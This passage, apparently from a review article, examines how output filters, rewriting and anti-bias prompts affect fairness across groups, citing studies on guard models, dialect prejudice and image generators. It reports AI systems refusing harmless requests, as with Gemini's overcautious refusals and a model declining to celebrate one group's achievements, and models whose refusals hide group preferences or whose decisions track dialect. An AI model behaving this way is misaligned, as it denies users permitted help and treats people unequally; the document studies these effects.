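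The most extreme result probably has a similar cause. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, compared with 26.2% of those about people from other regions. The sexual word list had also flagged 99.3% of the Central American sentences. The pattern doesn't hold for every marginalised group. Llama Guard and MD-Judge flagged sentences about non-binary people slightly less often than sentences about men, although the paper's text implies the opposite.

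Two linguistics students reviewed 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those that a guard model had flagged. This figure is not the guard model's error rate. The students were deciding whether a document should stay in a collection of training data, and a researcher can reasonably want a model to learn from an advertisement for sex work without wanting an assistant to write one. The sample was also deliberately chosen to include many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

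Changing only the identity word gives better evidence of what triggers a filter. In *Watching the Watchers*, Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer (2024) did this with commercial moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They used about 35,000 pairs of sentences, one naming a majority group and the other a minority. Most minority words raised the toxicity score, and words for LGBTQ+ people did so for every service and both sets of sentences. The effects were generally small, and a small increase changes a filter's decision only when the score is already close to the threshold. The test therefore shows a bias in the scores but doesn't measure how many more texts the services would block.

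Hartmann and colleagues also found that all four services tended to flag too much speech about people of colour and LGBTQ+ people, while most failed to reliably detect hatred of disabled, Asian and Latin American people. An operator can't solve both problems by switching services, because the services make different trade-offs. On one balanced set of 50,000 texts, Google's service wrongly flagged 41.3% of harmless texts and missed 12.0% of hateful ones, while OpenAI's wrongly flagged 8.4% and missed 37.3%. The test used online posts and 2024 versions of the services.

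#### Dialect, and a metric that misses filters

In an early example from Welbl and colleagues, Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, rated 27.9% of tweets in African American English as probably toxic, compared with 15.4% of tweets in a dialect associated with white Americans. The tweets differed in content, so this gap alone doesn't prove the classifier was wrong. But when a model continued tweets in each dialect, the classifier also rated the continuations of the African American English tweets as more toxic, while human raters saw almost no difference. The human ratings covered only 100 continuations per dialect.

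As real toxicity becomes rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of what a classifier flags. Welbl and colleagues trained a model on text from which they had removed most documents with even a slight chance of being toxic. Among the outputs that Perspective API still rated as toxic, 30.2% contained the word "gay", compared with 4.1% for the ordinary model. One high-scoring output was a tourist guide's recommendation of a city for "a gay and lesbian weekend break".

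Training on the heavily filtered data also made the model worse at predicting text about women than text about men, and its predictions worsened more for African American English than for the dialect associated with white Americans. These effects come from changing the model, so they don't show that an output filter has the same effect. The metric used to find them is also almost useless for output filters.

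That metric, called loss, measures how poorly a model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Suppose an output filter lets through only a share *ε* of the texts it objects to, and the system generates new ones until a text passes. The filter can then raise the loss per token on a text of *n* tokens by at most

$$\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

If the filter passed only one in 100 million texts about actresses, the loss on a 500-token text would rise by at most 0.04. The model's loss on such texts was about 3.4, so blocking almost all of them would raise the metric by only about 1%. Calculating the share of answers that pass for each group would reveal the problem.

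#### Pictures of women and men

Hao and colleagues tested an image filter on 40,904 pictures. Their classifier scored each picture for sexual content, and the filter blocked those with the top 5% of scores. For prompts that didn't specify gender, it blocked 4.8% of pictures showing feminine-looking people and 3.1% of those showing masculine-looking people.

This could mean that the model drew women in a more sexual way, or that the classifier gave women higher scores for similar pictures, in which case the filter adds a disparity of its own. Nobody labelled the pictures by hand for this comparison, so the data can't separate the two explanations. Many of the blocked pictures may have been harmless, because the cut-off was a score of only about 0.09 out of 1. A filter that always blocks the highest-scoring 5% of pictures will do so even when none of them are explicit.

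The gap also depended on the prompts. When prompts specified gender, the filter blocked 3.6% of pictures of women and 3.7% of pictures of men. For matched prompts, such as "a female doctor sits in an office" and its male equivalent, it blocked 1.2% of pictures of women and 2.4% of pictures of men. The researchers describe these results as equal to within one percentage point, but they treat a 1.7-point gap as unequal, and the rates for matched prompts differ by almost as much, 1.2 points.

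### Harmful requests in African languages

Filters can also fail a group by missing harm. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, October 2026) tested guard models in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Zulu. The test covered users' requests rather than assistants' answers, so it concerns input filters. The test set had two safe and two unsafe requests for each of about 250 local situations per language. Speakers of each language checked the translations from English and labelled the requests.

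Nearly half of the guard models had an F1 score of 53.1% or lower, averaged over safe and unsafe requests, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. Llama Guard models and WildGuard mostly missed harmful requests, while the other guard models more often flagged harmless ones. A Hausa speaker could therefore get too little protection from one product and too many blocks from another, even if both use the same underlying model.

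The two errors harm different people. Flagging a harmless request harms the person who sent it, while missing a request for propaganda against a local ethnic group can endanger members of that group, even though it may not harm the sender.

When a filter misses an unsafe request, the assistant's failure to give a usable answer can hide the miss. Azime and colleagues found that assistants often failed to help with unsafe requests in African languages because their replies were garbled or incomplete, not because they recognised the danger. An audit that counted every unhelpful reply as a refusal would overstate how safe the system was. The system could also become less safe as the assistant's Hausa improved, if the filter kept missing the same requests.

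### Stereotypes that pass the filter

The opening example assumed that the filter catches 90% of stereotyped answers, which is probably too high. Guard models generally screen for hatred, threats and sexual content, and an assistant's stereotypes are often polite. If the filter caught only 10% of them, stereotypes would make up 9.1% of group A's delivered answers and 18.4% of group B's, only slightly less than without a filter.

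*DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, September 2026) tested this with conversations about 240 stereotypes. GPT-4o-mini played the user, with instructions to steer each conversation towards a stereotype without stating it outright, and adapted each question to the previous answer. Six small or inexpensive models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, played the assistant. Under the more probing of two sets of instructions, 15% to 26% of conversations contained at least one biased answer within five turns.

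The researchers then ran ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, over the finished conversations. If it gave a question or an answer a harm score of at least 0.5, they treated the rest of the conversation as blocked. Some answers that passed were still biased, which is unsurprising because the models' answers averaged between 0.05 and 0.10 on ShieldGemma's hate speech rule.

On an older test with scripted questions, ShieldGemma had blocked most conversations by the fifth turn. But many of those questions were openly offensive, and ShieldGemma checked the questions as well as the answers. A filter that blocks a user's insult may still miss an assistant's calm agreement with a prejudice, so a company that tested its filter only with offensive scripts would overestimate its effect on stereotypes in ordinary conversation.

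The exact amount of bias that passed is uncertain because GPT-4o-mini decided which answers were biased, and it agreed with the majority of three human raters on 79% of a sample of 125 answers. Some of the labels are also debatable. In one conversation, the assistant called it "a valid concern" that children might be more trouble than they are worth, then mentioned the rewards of parenthood. Both GPT-4o-mini and the human majority labelled this answer as biased. The test compares stereotypes about different subjects rather than answers to different groups of users, so it shows what a filter can miss but doesn't measure a gap between users.

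Ending a conversation at the first block, as the researchers did in their analysis, can also turn a small access gap into a large one. If a filter blocks 2% of one group's turns and 4% of another's, and blocks are independent across turns, then after ten turns it will have ended 18% of the first group's conversations and 34% of the second's. An audit of single answers would find a gap of only 2 points.

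### Equal error rates and levelling down

A natural goal is for the filter itself to satisfy equalised odds, meaning that it wrongly blocks the same share of each group's acceptable answers and misses the same share of each group's harmful ones. Hao and colleagues recommend something similar, but they would compare how often the filter blocks each group's answers rather than how often it is wrong.

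Equal error rates would prevent the filter from favouring a group through its own mistakes, but they wouldn't correct a disparity in the model. The filter in the opening example already has equal error rates. For both groups, it misses 10% of stereotyped answers and blocks no acceptable ones. It still blocks twice as many requests from group B, because the model gives group B twice as many stereotyped answers.

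An operator could equalize blocking by also withholding 9 of the 91 answers that group A receives, chosen at random. The filter would then block 18% of requests from each group. Good answers would fall from 70% to about 63% of group A's requests and stay at 50% for group B. This would close the gap in blocking and narrow the gap in good answers without making anyone better off.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They argue that it is common in systems that make decisions about people, because researchers usually define fairness as a small gap and then look for the most accurate system that has one. A screening tool that detects more cancers in one group than in another can satisfy such a definition by missing more cancers in the better-served group. They object to losses that do nothing for the worse-off group,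 but accept that some losses for the better-off group may be necessary to help others.

Azime and colleagues report that models that were better at recognising unsafe requests often had larger gaps between English and African languages. A company that chose its filter by the size of the gap alone might therefore pick one that did little better than chance in every language.

Two arguments support levelling down in some cases. If an assistant writes better job applications for one group, the other group's applicants lose by comparison, so removing the advantage could help them even if their letters don't improve. A rule that forbids any gap might also push a company to improve its service for the worse-off group, since the alternative is to make the product worse for its other customers. Neither argument supports levelling down for medical questions, where one patient's good answer takes nothing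 from another. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that developers can rarely justify levelling down in practice, partly because they seldom collect the evidence needed.

They propose minimum rates instead, which they call "levelling up". Each group must reach an acceptable level of performance, but the system may perform better for some groups. For a filter, the rule might require it to catch at least 80% of harmful requests in every language and wrongly block no more than 5% of harmless ones. For the system in the opening example, it might require good answers to at least 60% of each group's requests. Withholding answers from group A could not meet that minimum, because group B would stay at 50%. Generating a new answer after each block would meet it by raising group B to 61%.

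Minimum rates still allow a gap between groups that meet them, and someone has to decide how high to set them. A company that set them low could meet them without changing anything. Adjusting a filter's threshold may not be enough to meet a strict pair of minimums, because a threshold that catches more harmful Hausa requests also blocks more harmless ones, so meeting both would require a better filter.

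A better filter for African languages seems achievable. Azime and colleagues trained a guard model with 270 million parameters on English and African-language examples, and it performed about as well as guard models up to 30 times its size. It still performed better in English than in the African languages. Its training and test examples came from much the same process, so it may do less well on requests from real users.

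## What rewriting and anti-bias instructions do to a gap

A rewriter can repair an answer that a filter could only withhold. For example, it can remove a stereotype from a useful answer about a medicine and keep the medical advice. But it can also change the advice by mistake, or make two groups' answers more alike in one respect and less alike in others.

### Rewriting a finished answer

Post-hoc rewriting edits a text after the model has finished it. To reduce a gap between two groups, the system works on a pair of texts, one for each group:

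1. A language model proposes an edit that would make one text more like the other.
2. A program or a second model checks that the edited text keeps its meaning.
3. A scoring rule measures the disparity between the two texts before and after the edit.
4. The system accepts the edit if the disparity has fallen and the meaning has survived. Otherwise it keeps the original.

Because the system keeps only edits that lower its own score, that score will fall even if the edits are worthless. Suppose the edits have no real effect, but random errors in the scores make the measured change vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. About half of the edits will appear to help, and keeping only those produces an average "improvement" of 0.2 points per pair. A fair test therefore needs a different judge to score the final texts.

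The method also needs both texts, and an ordinary chat produces only one. To use the method in a chat, a company would have to generate a second answer for an imaginary user from another group. The method is better suited to advertising and public information campaigns, since their organisers often write a separate message for each audience.

### An experiment with climate messages

Islam (2026), in *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, tested rewriting on persuasive messages about climate change that GPT-4o, Llama-3.3 and Mistral-Large-2.1 had written for men or women in four age groups. The messages in each pair came from the same model and shared a stance, theme and region, but addressed different audiences. There were 660 gender pairs and 1,980 age pairs. The age pairs came from 330 sets of four messages, each of which gives six pairs.

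Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, proposed the edits, and DeepSeek-V3.1 helped select them. Gemma-4-31B then rated how much the two messages in each final pair differed in assertiveness, certainty, warmth and how strongly they told the reader to act. It was not shown the audiences or which messages Qwen had edited. Each rating ran from 0 (no meaningful difference) to 3 (a strong difference), and the main result is the average of the four ratings.

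The system accepted an edit only if DeepSeek's own ratings of these differences fell. The edited message also had to score at least 0.60 on two measures of word overlap with the original and be 80–125% of the original's length. The table compares a rule that edited whichever message gave the better result with one that edited both.

| Result | One message edited, gender | One message edited, age | Both edited, gender | Both edited, age |
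|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs edited | 36.7% | 39.3% | 17.9% | 15.8% |
| Change in average disparity | −0.022 | −0.026 | −0.027 | −0.030 |
| Pairs flagged for a possible change of meaning | 24.1% | 23.0% | 15.5% | 14.0% |

A simpler rule, which always edited the less forcefully worded message, reduced the disparity by 0.018 for age. Its reduction of 0.009 for gender could have been due to chance. Choosing which message to edit worked better mainly because it let the system edit more pairs.

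The reductions in the table are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are very small. Gemma had rated the original messages 0.71 apart for gender and 0.82 for age, so rewriting removed only 3–4% of the disparity, partly because most pairs didn't change. Among the pairs that did, the disparity fell by about 0.06 when the system edited one message and by 0.15 to 0.19 when it edited both. Islam warns that these results don't show a practical benefit, since the experiment didn't measure whether readers would notice.

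The risk that an edit changes a message's meaning looks larger than the benefit. Automated checks flagged about 60% of the pairs with one edited message and nearly 90% of those with two. The checks are rough, so many flags may be false alarms, but one accepted edit changed both the age group the message addressed and what it recommended. Word overlap is a poor safeguard against such errors, because deleting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while barely changing the overlap.

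### When closing one gap widens another

In a further test, Islam used edits aimed at a different measure, the Persuasion Bias Index. A program calculates it from the words of a single message:

$$\text{PBI}=\text{agency}+\text{certainty}+0.1\times\text{imperative force}.$$

Agency here means language that presents people as active and capable, and imperative force comes from commands. The targeted gap is the difference between the two messages' index values. One method changed words by fixed rules, another applied every rewrite that Qwen proposed, and a third kept only the rewrites that passed checks on the index and word overlap. None required the differences in framing to shrink.

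All three methods narrowed the targeted gap. The fixed rules cut it by more than half, from 0.727 to 0.309 for gender and from 0.744 to 0.298 for age. But the messages became less alike overall, according to scores from both Gemma and a second evaluator, Olmo-3.1-32B. The table shows the increase in average disparity on the same scale of 0 to 3.

| Method | Gemma, gender | Gemma, age | Olmo, gender | Olmo, age |
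|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | +0.053 | +0.041 | +0.063 | +0.053 |
| All of Qwen's rewrites | +0.090 | +0.068 | +0.103 | +0.094 |
| Rewrites that passed the checks | +0.033 | +0.027 | +0.046 | +0.038 |

For example, suppose message A scores 0.8 for agency and 0.2 for certainty, while message B scores 0.2 for both. Ignoring commands, their index values are 1.0 and 0.4. Adding confident phrases to B until its certainty reaches 0.8 raises its index to 1.0 and closes the index gap. But the messages still differ by 0.6 in agency, and now also by 0.6 in certainty.

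Warmth is another possible cause, because the index doesn't measure it. The original messages for women used warmer words than those for men, and messages for older people used warmer words than those for younger people. An edit can match the index values without removing these differences in warmth, or make a message colder by making it more forceful. Islam's experiment doesn't establish which explanation is right.

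Both evaluators found an increase for every method, so the direction of the result is well supported for these messages. The size of the increase is much less certain. Gemma and Olmo gave the same rating only 25–69% of the time, depending on what they were rating, and Olmo's average ratings were up to 0.78 higher. Comparing each evaluator's ratings before and after the edits removes any constant difference between the evaluators, but it doesn't show that either one's ratings match those of human readers. In a small check, one person's ratings of 160 pairs correlated only weakly to modestly with the models' ratings (0.21 to 0.35).

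A smaller gap can also be a bad outcome. If the message for men is manipulative, a rewriter could close the gap by making the message for women equally manipulative. Islam therefore recommends checking whether rewriting has made either message more persuasive, as well as whether it has made the two more similar.

### Instructions added before the answer

An instruction to be fair acts before the model writes anything, so it isn't an output-side guardrail. But like a rewriter, it leaves the model unchanged, and a company can add such an instruction in minutes.

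#### Personalities

Many companies use instructions to give an assistant a personality. In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) tested whether a kinder personality makes a model fairer. They told GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3.2 to act like someone high or low in one of six traits, including agreeableness and honesty. The models continued sentences about people from different groups, and a program scored the text from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive).

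A more positive tone doesn't by itself reduce the gap between groups. If a model's descriptions of one group score 0.2 for positive tone and its descriptions of another score 0.4, a cheerful personality might raise the scores to 0.4 and 0.6, leaving the gap at 0.2. Feng and colleagues therefore measured the average difference between groups separately from the overall tone.

The instructions often changed the tone considerably. But chance could readily explain the change in the gap between groups in all but a small minority of the 144 combinations of model, personality and type of group. Some of the other changes widened the gap. GPT-4o-mini's racial gap narrowed by 0.11 when it acted agreeable, but its religious gap widened by 0.10 under an instruction about emotionality. Llama's gender gap widened by 0.28 when it acted disagreeable. On BBQ, the multiple-choice test of stereotypes, no personality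 reduced bias systematically.

The paper's subtitle states that personality instructions redistribute bias rather than reduce it. The sentence-completion results better support the weaker claim that these instructions usually had no clear effect on the gaps. None of the instructions asked for fairness, so the study can't show whether a direct request would have reduced the gaps. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agreeable and honest personalities lowered measured bias and toxicity, though some of the apparent improvement came from flattery.

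#### A fairness sentence for a hiring manager

Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, did test a direct request. Their experiment began as a 2024 master's thesis, so the models are old: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Mistral 7B and three versions of Llama 2. Each model acted as a hiring manager and assessed 120 real résumés under different names or pronouns. It rated how qualified each candidate was, decided whether to hire them and proposed a salary.

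Without any anti-bias instruction, the models were on average 14% more likely to hire women than men with identical résumés, but most of them recommended lower pay for women. The researchers then told the models to uphold "diversity, equity, and inclusion" by judging candidates fairly, asked them to explain their answers, or did both. None of these approaches reduced bias consistently.

The published significance tests suggest that the fairness sentence often made hiring decisions more unequal. When GPT-3.5's prompts included candidates' pronouns, chance could easily explain the gender differences in its original decisions (*p* = 0.26). With the fairness sentence, the *p*-value was about 10<sup>−87</sup>, far too small for chance to be a plausible explanation. The evidence of a gender difference in hiring became stronger in 11 of 13 comparisons. With similar numbers of answers, such a large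 change in the *p*-value usually means that the difference grew, although a *p*-value doesn't itself measure the size of a difference. Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that models may overcompensate when a question seems likely to expose bias.

The paper's bias score partly hides this pattern. The score is the average of one minus the *p*-value, so *p*-values of 0.01 and 10<sup>−87</sup> give nearly identical scores of 0.99 and 1.00. A model with no bias would score about 0.5 on average rather than 0, because its *p*-values would vary by chance. Counting how often the score fell is therefore a weak test of whether an instruction worked.

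Asking for reasons had a clearer effect. It lowered hiring rates by 15–40%, which can narrow a gap without making the decisions fairer. Suppose a model hires 60% of women and 50% of men. If both rates fall by 40%, it hires 36% and 30%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, but women are still 1.2 times as likely to be hired.

#### Answering, rewording and revising

Lim and colleagues got better results with DeFrame, which combines instructions with rewriting to make bias depend less on how a question is worded. The model goes through these steps:

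1. It answers the question.
2. It rewords the question the opposite way, for example from whether men are more rational to whether women are more emotional.
3. It writes short guidelines for answering both versions fairly and consistently.
4. It revises its first answer using the guidelines.

Across eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, DeFrame reduced the average bias score on BBQ by 93% and the difference between wordings by 92%. Other anti-bias prompts also lowered bias on BBQ, but they often left large differences between wordings on an open-ended test and sometimes made results worse on a test of yes-or-no decisions about people.

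Much of the benefit came from asking the model to revise its answers. In the open-ended test, Llama-3.1-8B originally gave harmful answers to 4.7% of prompts. The rate fell to 2.9% when the model only revised its answers, 2.4% when it also wrote guidelines, and 1.7% with the full DeFrame method. DeFrame also reduced the gap between the two wordings from 3.1 percentage points to 1.7.

The BBQ result is good evidence that DeFrame makes small models rely less on stereotypes when they lack information. Each question has a known right answer, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. But the right answer was always "unknown", so a method that made models always choose "unknown" would score just as well. A company would need to check that the model still answers when the text does contain the information, and pay for four model calls per question instead of one. The tests concerned people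 described in the questions, so they don't show whether DeFrame reduces gaps between users.

### Rewriting requests for pictures

An image product can rewrite the user's request before the image model receives it. For example, it might turn "a doctor" into "a Black woman working as a doctor" and vary the description from one request to the next. This can change who appears in the pictures without retraining the model. But if the product doesn't show the new wording, users can't tell why they got a particular picture.

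*Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* gives an example of both effects. When asked for "a scientist", OpenAI's DALL-E drew women in 76% of its pictures, compared with 4% for the open model SDXL. DALL-E's system also revised a prompt that asked it not to make changes. The comparison can't show how much of the 76% came from rewriting, because the underlying image models differ too. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company was researching ways to adjust user prompts to make its video generator, Sora, less biased, according to a news report reposted by the AI Incident Database.

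Rewriting can be done openly. Nizam and Davis tested a version in which the user chooses the target shares, a language model rewrites the prompts to match, and the system records the target. It moved the output closer to equal shares on four older image models. If the user asks for real-world shares instead, the language model has to look them up and may get them wrong, so the system also logs its sources and confidence.

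#### Gemini's historical pictures

A rule that adds variety to every request fails when the context limits who can appear. In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini found that it drew people of various races as Nazi-era German soldiers and added non-white people to pictures of the American Founding Fathers, as MobileSyrup reported in *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024). Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people about three weeks after launching the feature.

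Raghavan (2024), the senior vice president responsible, gave Google's explanation in a post titled *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be the same ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model had become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests. Raghavan wrote that Google had not intended Gemini to refuse to depict any particular group.

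Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* describes pictures that often downplayed or ignored white people. According to Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation*, some critics blamed a "pro-diversity bias" in Google's culture, while others saw a good-faith but imperfect attempt to show variety. These views are partly compatible, since Google did choose to promote variety and says it didn't intend the results. Raghavan's post doesn't specify whether the tuning changed the model, rewrote the prompts or both, so the case is evidence about diversity rules in general, not about prompt rewriting alone.

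An audit could easily miss this failure. Suppose 95% of requests leave the person's appearance open and 5% concern a historical group. A rule that adds variety everywhere could improve results for the first kind of request and make them worse for the second. An audit that used only requests such as "a doctor" would show only the improvement.

*Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) tested image systems on both kinds of request. Methods for increasing diversity often added it even where it was implausible, notably in Adobe Firefly. Rewriting prompts based on context achieved a better balance. This suggests that the main problem is applying one rule to every request, and that prompt rewriting can work if the system first determines what the request leaves unspecified.

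#### The US executive order

The pictures later influenced American policy. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers, and another that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races. The second complaint describes a refusal gap between subject groups.

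The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, includes historical accuracy. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's list of objectionable practices includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". The order doesn't regulate what companies sell to the public.

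The administration argues that the government has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. Trump said more bluntly that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025). The argument is strongest for historical pictures, which can be factually wrong. It is weaker for a request such as "a doctor", because no single mix of people is accurate and leaving the prompt alone passes on whatever imbalance the model has. The exception for judgments that users can see may leave room for a declared target like the one Nizam and Davis propose, but silent rewriting would be harder to defend.

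The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) explains how agencies should apply the order. New contracts for language models must include the two principles. Agencies may also ask suppliers about system instructions, content filters and the results of bias tests. This information could help outsiders separate a model's own behaviour from the effects of the instructions and filters around it. Although images helped prompt the order, the guidance on documentation applies to image generators only "where practicable".

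In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) supports the goal of unbiased and nonpartisan systems but doubts that the memo will achieve it. Suppliers can evaluate their own models, and user complaints may go only to the supplier. Agencies have to change existing contracts only as far as practicable, and the largest AI companies already had contracts. Hickok also accuses the administration of applying its standard selectively, citing its expanded use of xAI's Grok despite evidence that Grok had produced conspiracy theories and Holocaust denial.

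#### Image systems since Gemini's failure

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports tests of both open requests and requests with a historically or otherwise fixed answer. It compares the image generator built into GPT-4o with the older DALL·E 3:

| Measure | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Women in pictures of one person | 14% | 21% |
| People labelled white in pictures of one person | 90% | 67% |
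| Open requests that produced more than one gender in 20 attempts | 35% | 46% |
| Pictures that matched a fixed answer, such as "the founding fathers" | 92% | 97% |

GPT-4o's pictures were more varied when the request was open and more accurate when it was specific, so variety and accuracy can improve together. But for more than half of the open requests, all 20 pictures still showed people of the same gender. OpenAI planned to add more diverse examples to post-training, which would change the model instead of the prompts. DALL·E 3's low share of women contrasts with the 76% for "a scientist", perhaps because the requests differed.

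Newer systems still have narrow defaults. In Balestri's tests, image models from Google and OpenAI drew almost only white people in January 2026, nearly two years after Gemini had produced too much variety. Those tests used different requests and labels from OpenAI's own tests, so they don't show that OpenAI's models became less varied.

OpenAI eventually wants open requests to produce people suited to the user's location. That could serve users better than one worldwide default, but it would make location a group signal. In an early example from the 2025 comparison of four image models, using a Ghanaian phone number added a Ghanaian flag to the pictures. A user in Ghana who asks for a picture of a doctor may want the doctor to look Ghanaian, but probably isn't asking for a flag.

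## Whether the disparity remains in the model

Critics of filters and anti-bias training often argue that the bias is still there underneath. This can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model would still produce the disparity without the guardrail | Answers to the same requests for every group, with the guardrail on and off |
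| The disparity still appears in settings the guardrail doesn't cover | Answers in a new setting, such as another task, dialect or language |
| The model's internal representations still encode the group difference | Measurements of the model's internal activity that distinguish the groups |

Removing an output filter would almost certainly bring back the disparity it hid, because the filter acts after the model has written its answer. Only the size of that disparity is uncertain. Refusals can also hide a disparity. *Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) reports that models had preferences between groups that their refusals concealed.

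Post-training cannot be switched off, so the nearest comparison is with the model before that training. This shows what the training changed, but not what the finished model would do if the training could be switched off. Any such comparison has to include every group, unlike the test of Llama with and without safeguards, which covered only African American English.

### From stated race to dialect

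Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, used dialect to signal race without mentioning it in the prompt. They inserted tweets written in African American English into sentences such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be" and measured how likely the models were to continue with adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy". They repeated this with tweets in standard English, including direct translations of the African American English tweets. For comparison, they also asked the models about African Americans directly.

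They tested 12 versions of models from GPT-2 to GPT-4, all now long out of date. To see the effect of human feedback, they compared GPT-3, which was trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. The table shows how favourable the most strongly associated adjectives were, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Names African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
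| Contains African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The associations with African Americans clearly improved, while the small change for dialect could easily be chance. But each average comes from only nine prompts, so the data can't rule out an improvement of about half a point for dialect. Hofmann and colleagues also write that models trained with human feedback show stronger dialect prejudice, but the increase in their comparison was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.3). The comparison does show that the difference between the two kinds of association grew.

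The prejudice also affected the models' decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 22.8% when it was in standard English. Most of the models tested were small, and none was a current assistant.

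#### Newer models

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) found a similar pattern in 19 newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Törnberg wrote 15 self-introductions and 20 messages in both dialects and asked the models yes-or-no questions about them. The table shows how much the share of "yes" answers changed when the text was in African American English.

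| Question | Average change, percentage points | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77.4 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −68.8 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person hireable? | −30.5 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person intelligent? | −17.9 | 16 of 19 |
| Does the text express anger? | +15.3 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9.1 | 18 of 19 |

Some of the gap in professional tone may reflect a judgment about what employers usually expect. That is a much weaker defence of the gap in intelligence, because both versions said the same thing.

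When Törnberg instead inserted names into short biographies, the effect on hireability reversed. Black names raised it by 3.1 points on average and Arab names by 7.6, and all 19 models favoured both groups over white names. He suggests that post-training has overcorrected the form of hiring bias that auditors most often look for. This is plausible, but he didn't compare models before and after post-training. The name and dialect tests also used different texts, so the switch from dialect to names may not explain the whole reversal.

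A stated identity does not always bring better treatment than dialect. In Haq and Saldías's Gemma experiment, stated profiles led to far more refusals than dialect did.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The gaps between dialects were larger when the models rated both tweets together than when they rated each separately. Naming the dialect in the prompt widened the gaps further, so an explicit label didn't produce the restraint that Hofmann and colleagues had seen when they named a race. Side-by-side rating resembles ranking job applicants, but it may exaggerate the problem because the paired tweets have the same meaning and differ in little except dialect, whereas two applicants' texts would also differ in content.

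### Associations in models that pass direct tests

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the task instead of the signal. GPT-4 had correctly answered 98% of BBQ's ambiguous questions by saying that there was not enough information. The researchers then gave it and seven other models lists of words and told them to write one of two group terms after each word.

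In one answer, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after five arts and humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" after five sciences and two humanities subjects. The score adds the share of each group's words that fit the stereotype and subtracts 1:

$$\text{score}=\frac{5}{7}+\frac{5}{7}-1=0.43.$$

A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means that every word fits the stereotype. On average, the eight models showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes.

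A second test measured bias in decisions. In one case, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a couple called Julia and Ben, then decided which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. GPT-4 was less biased when it considered one person at a time and answered yes or no.

Forced choices can turn a slight association into a large score. If a model assigns the stereotyped pairing a 55% probability and always picks the most likely answer, it will choose the stereotype every time. The scores are therefore better evidence that an association exists than of how strong it is.

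Bai and colleagues also found that a one-point rise in GPT-4's word score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%. But GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so its decision may have followed from the word list it had just written.

#### Repeating the word test

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word test on newer models, using the 15 stereotypes that had produced consistent bias before. It ran the test with and without reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

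| Models | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The associations therefore persisted in newer models, but reasoning greatly reduced them in two of the four families. The evidence is cleaner for Claude, because the OpenAI comparison used a different model for each condition. Reasoning did not similarly reduce associations unrelated to social groups, such as the negative overtones of the word "cause". This suggests that it doesn't simply weaken everything a model has learned from word patterns. It may instead help some models recognise and avoid familiar stereotypes.

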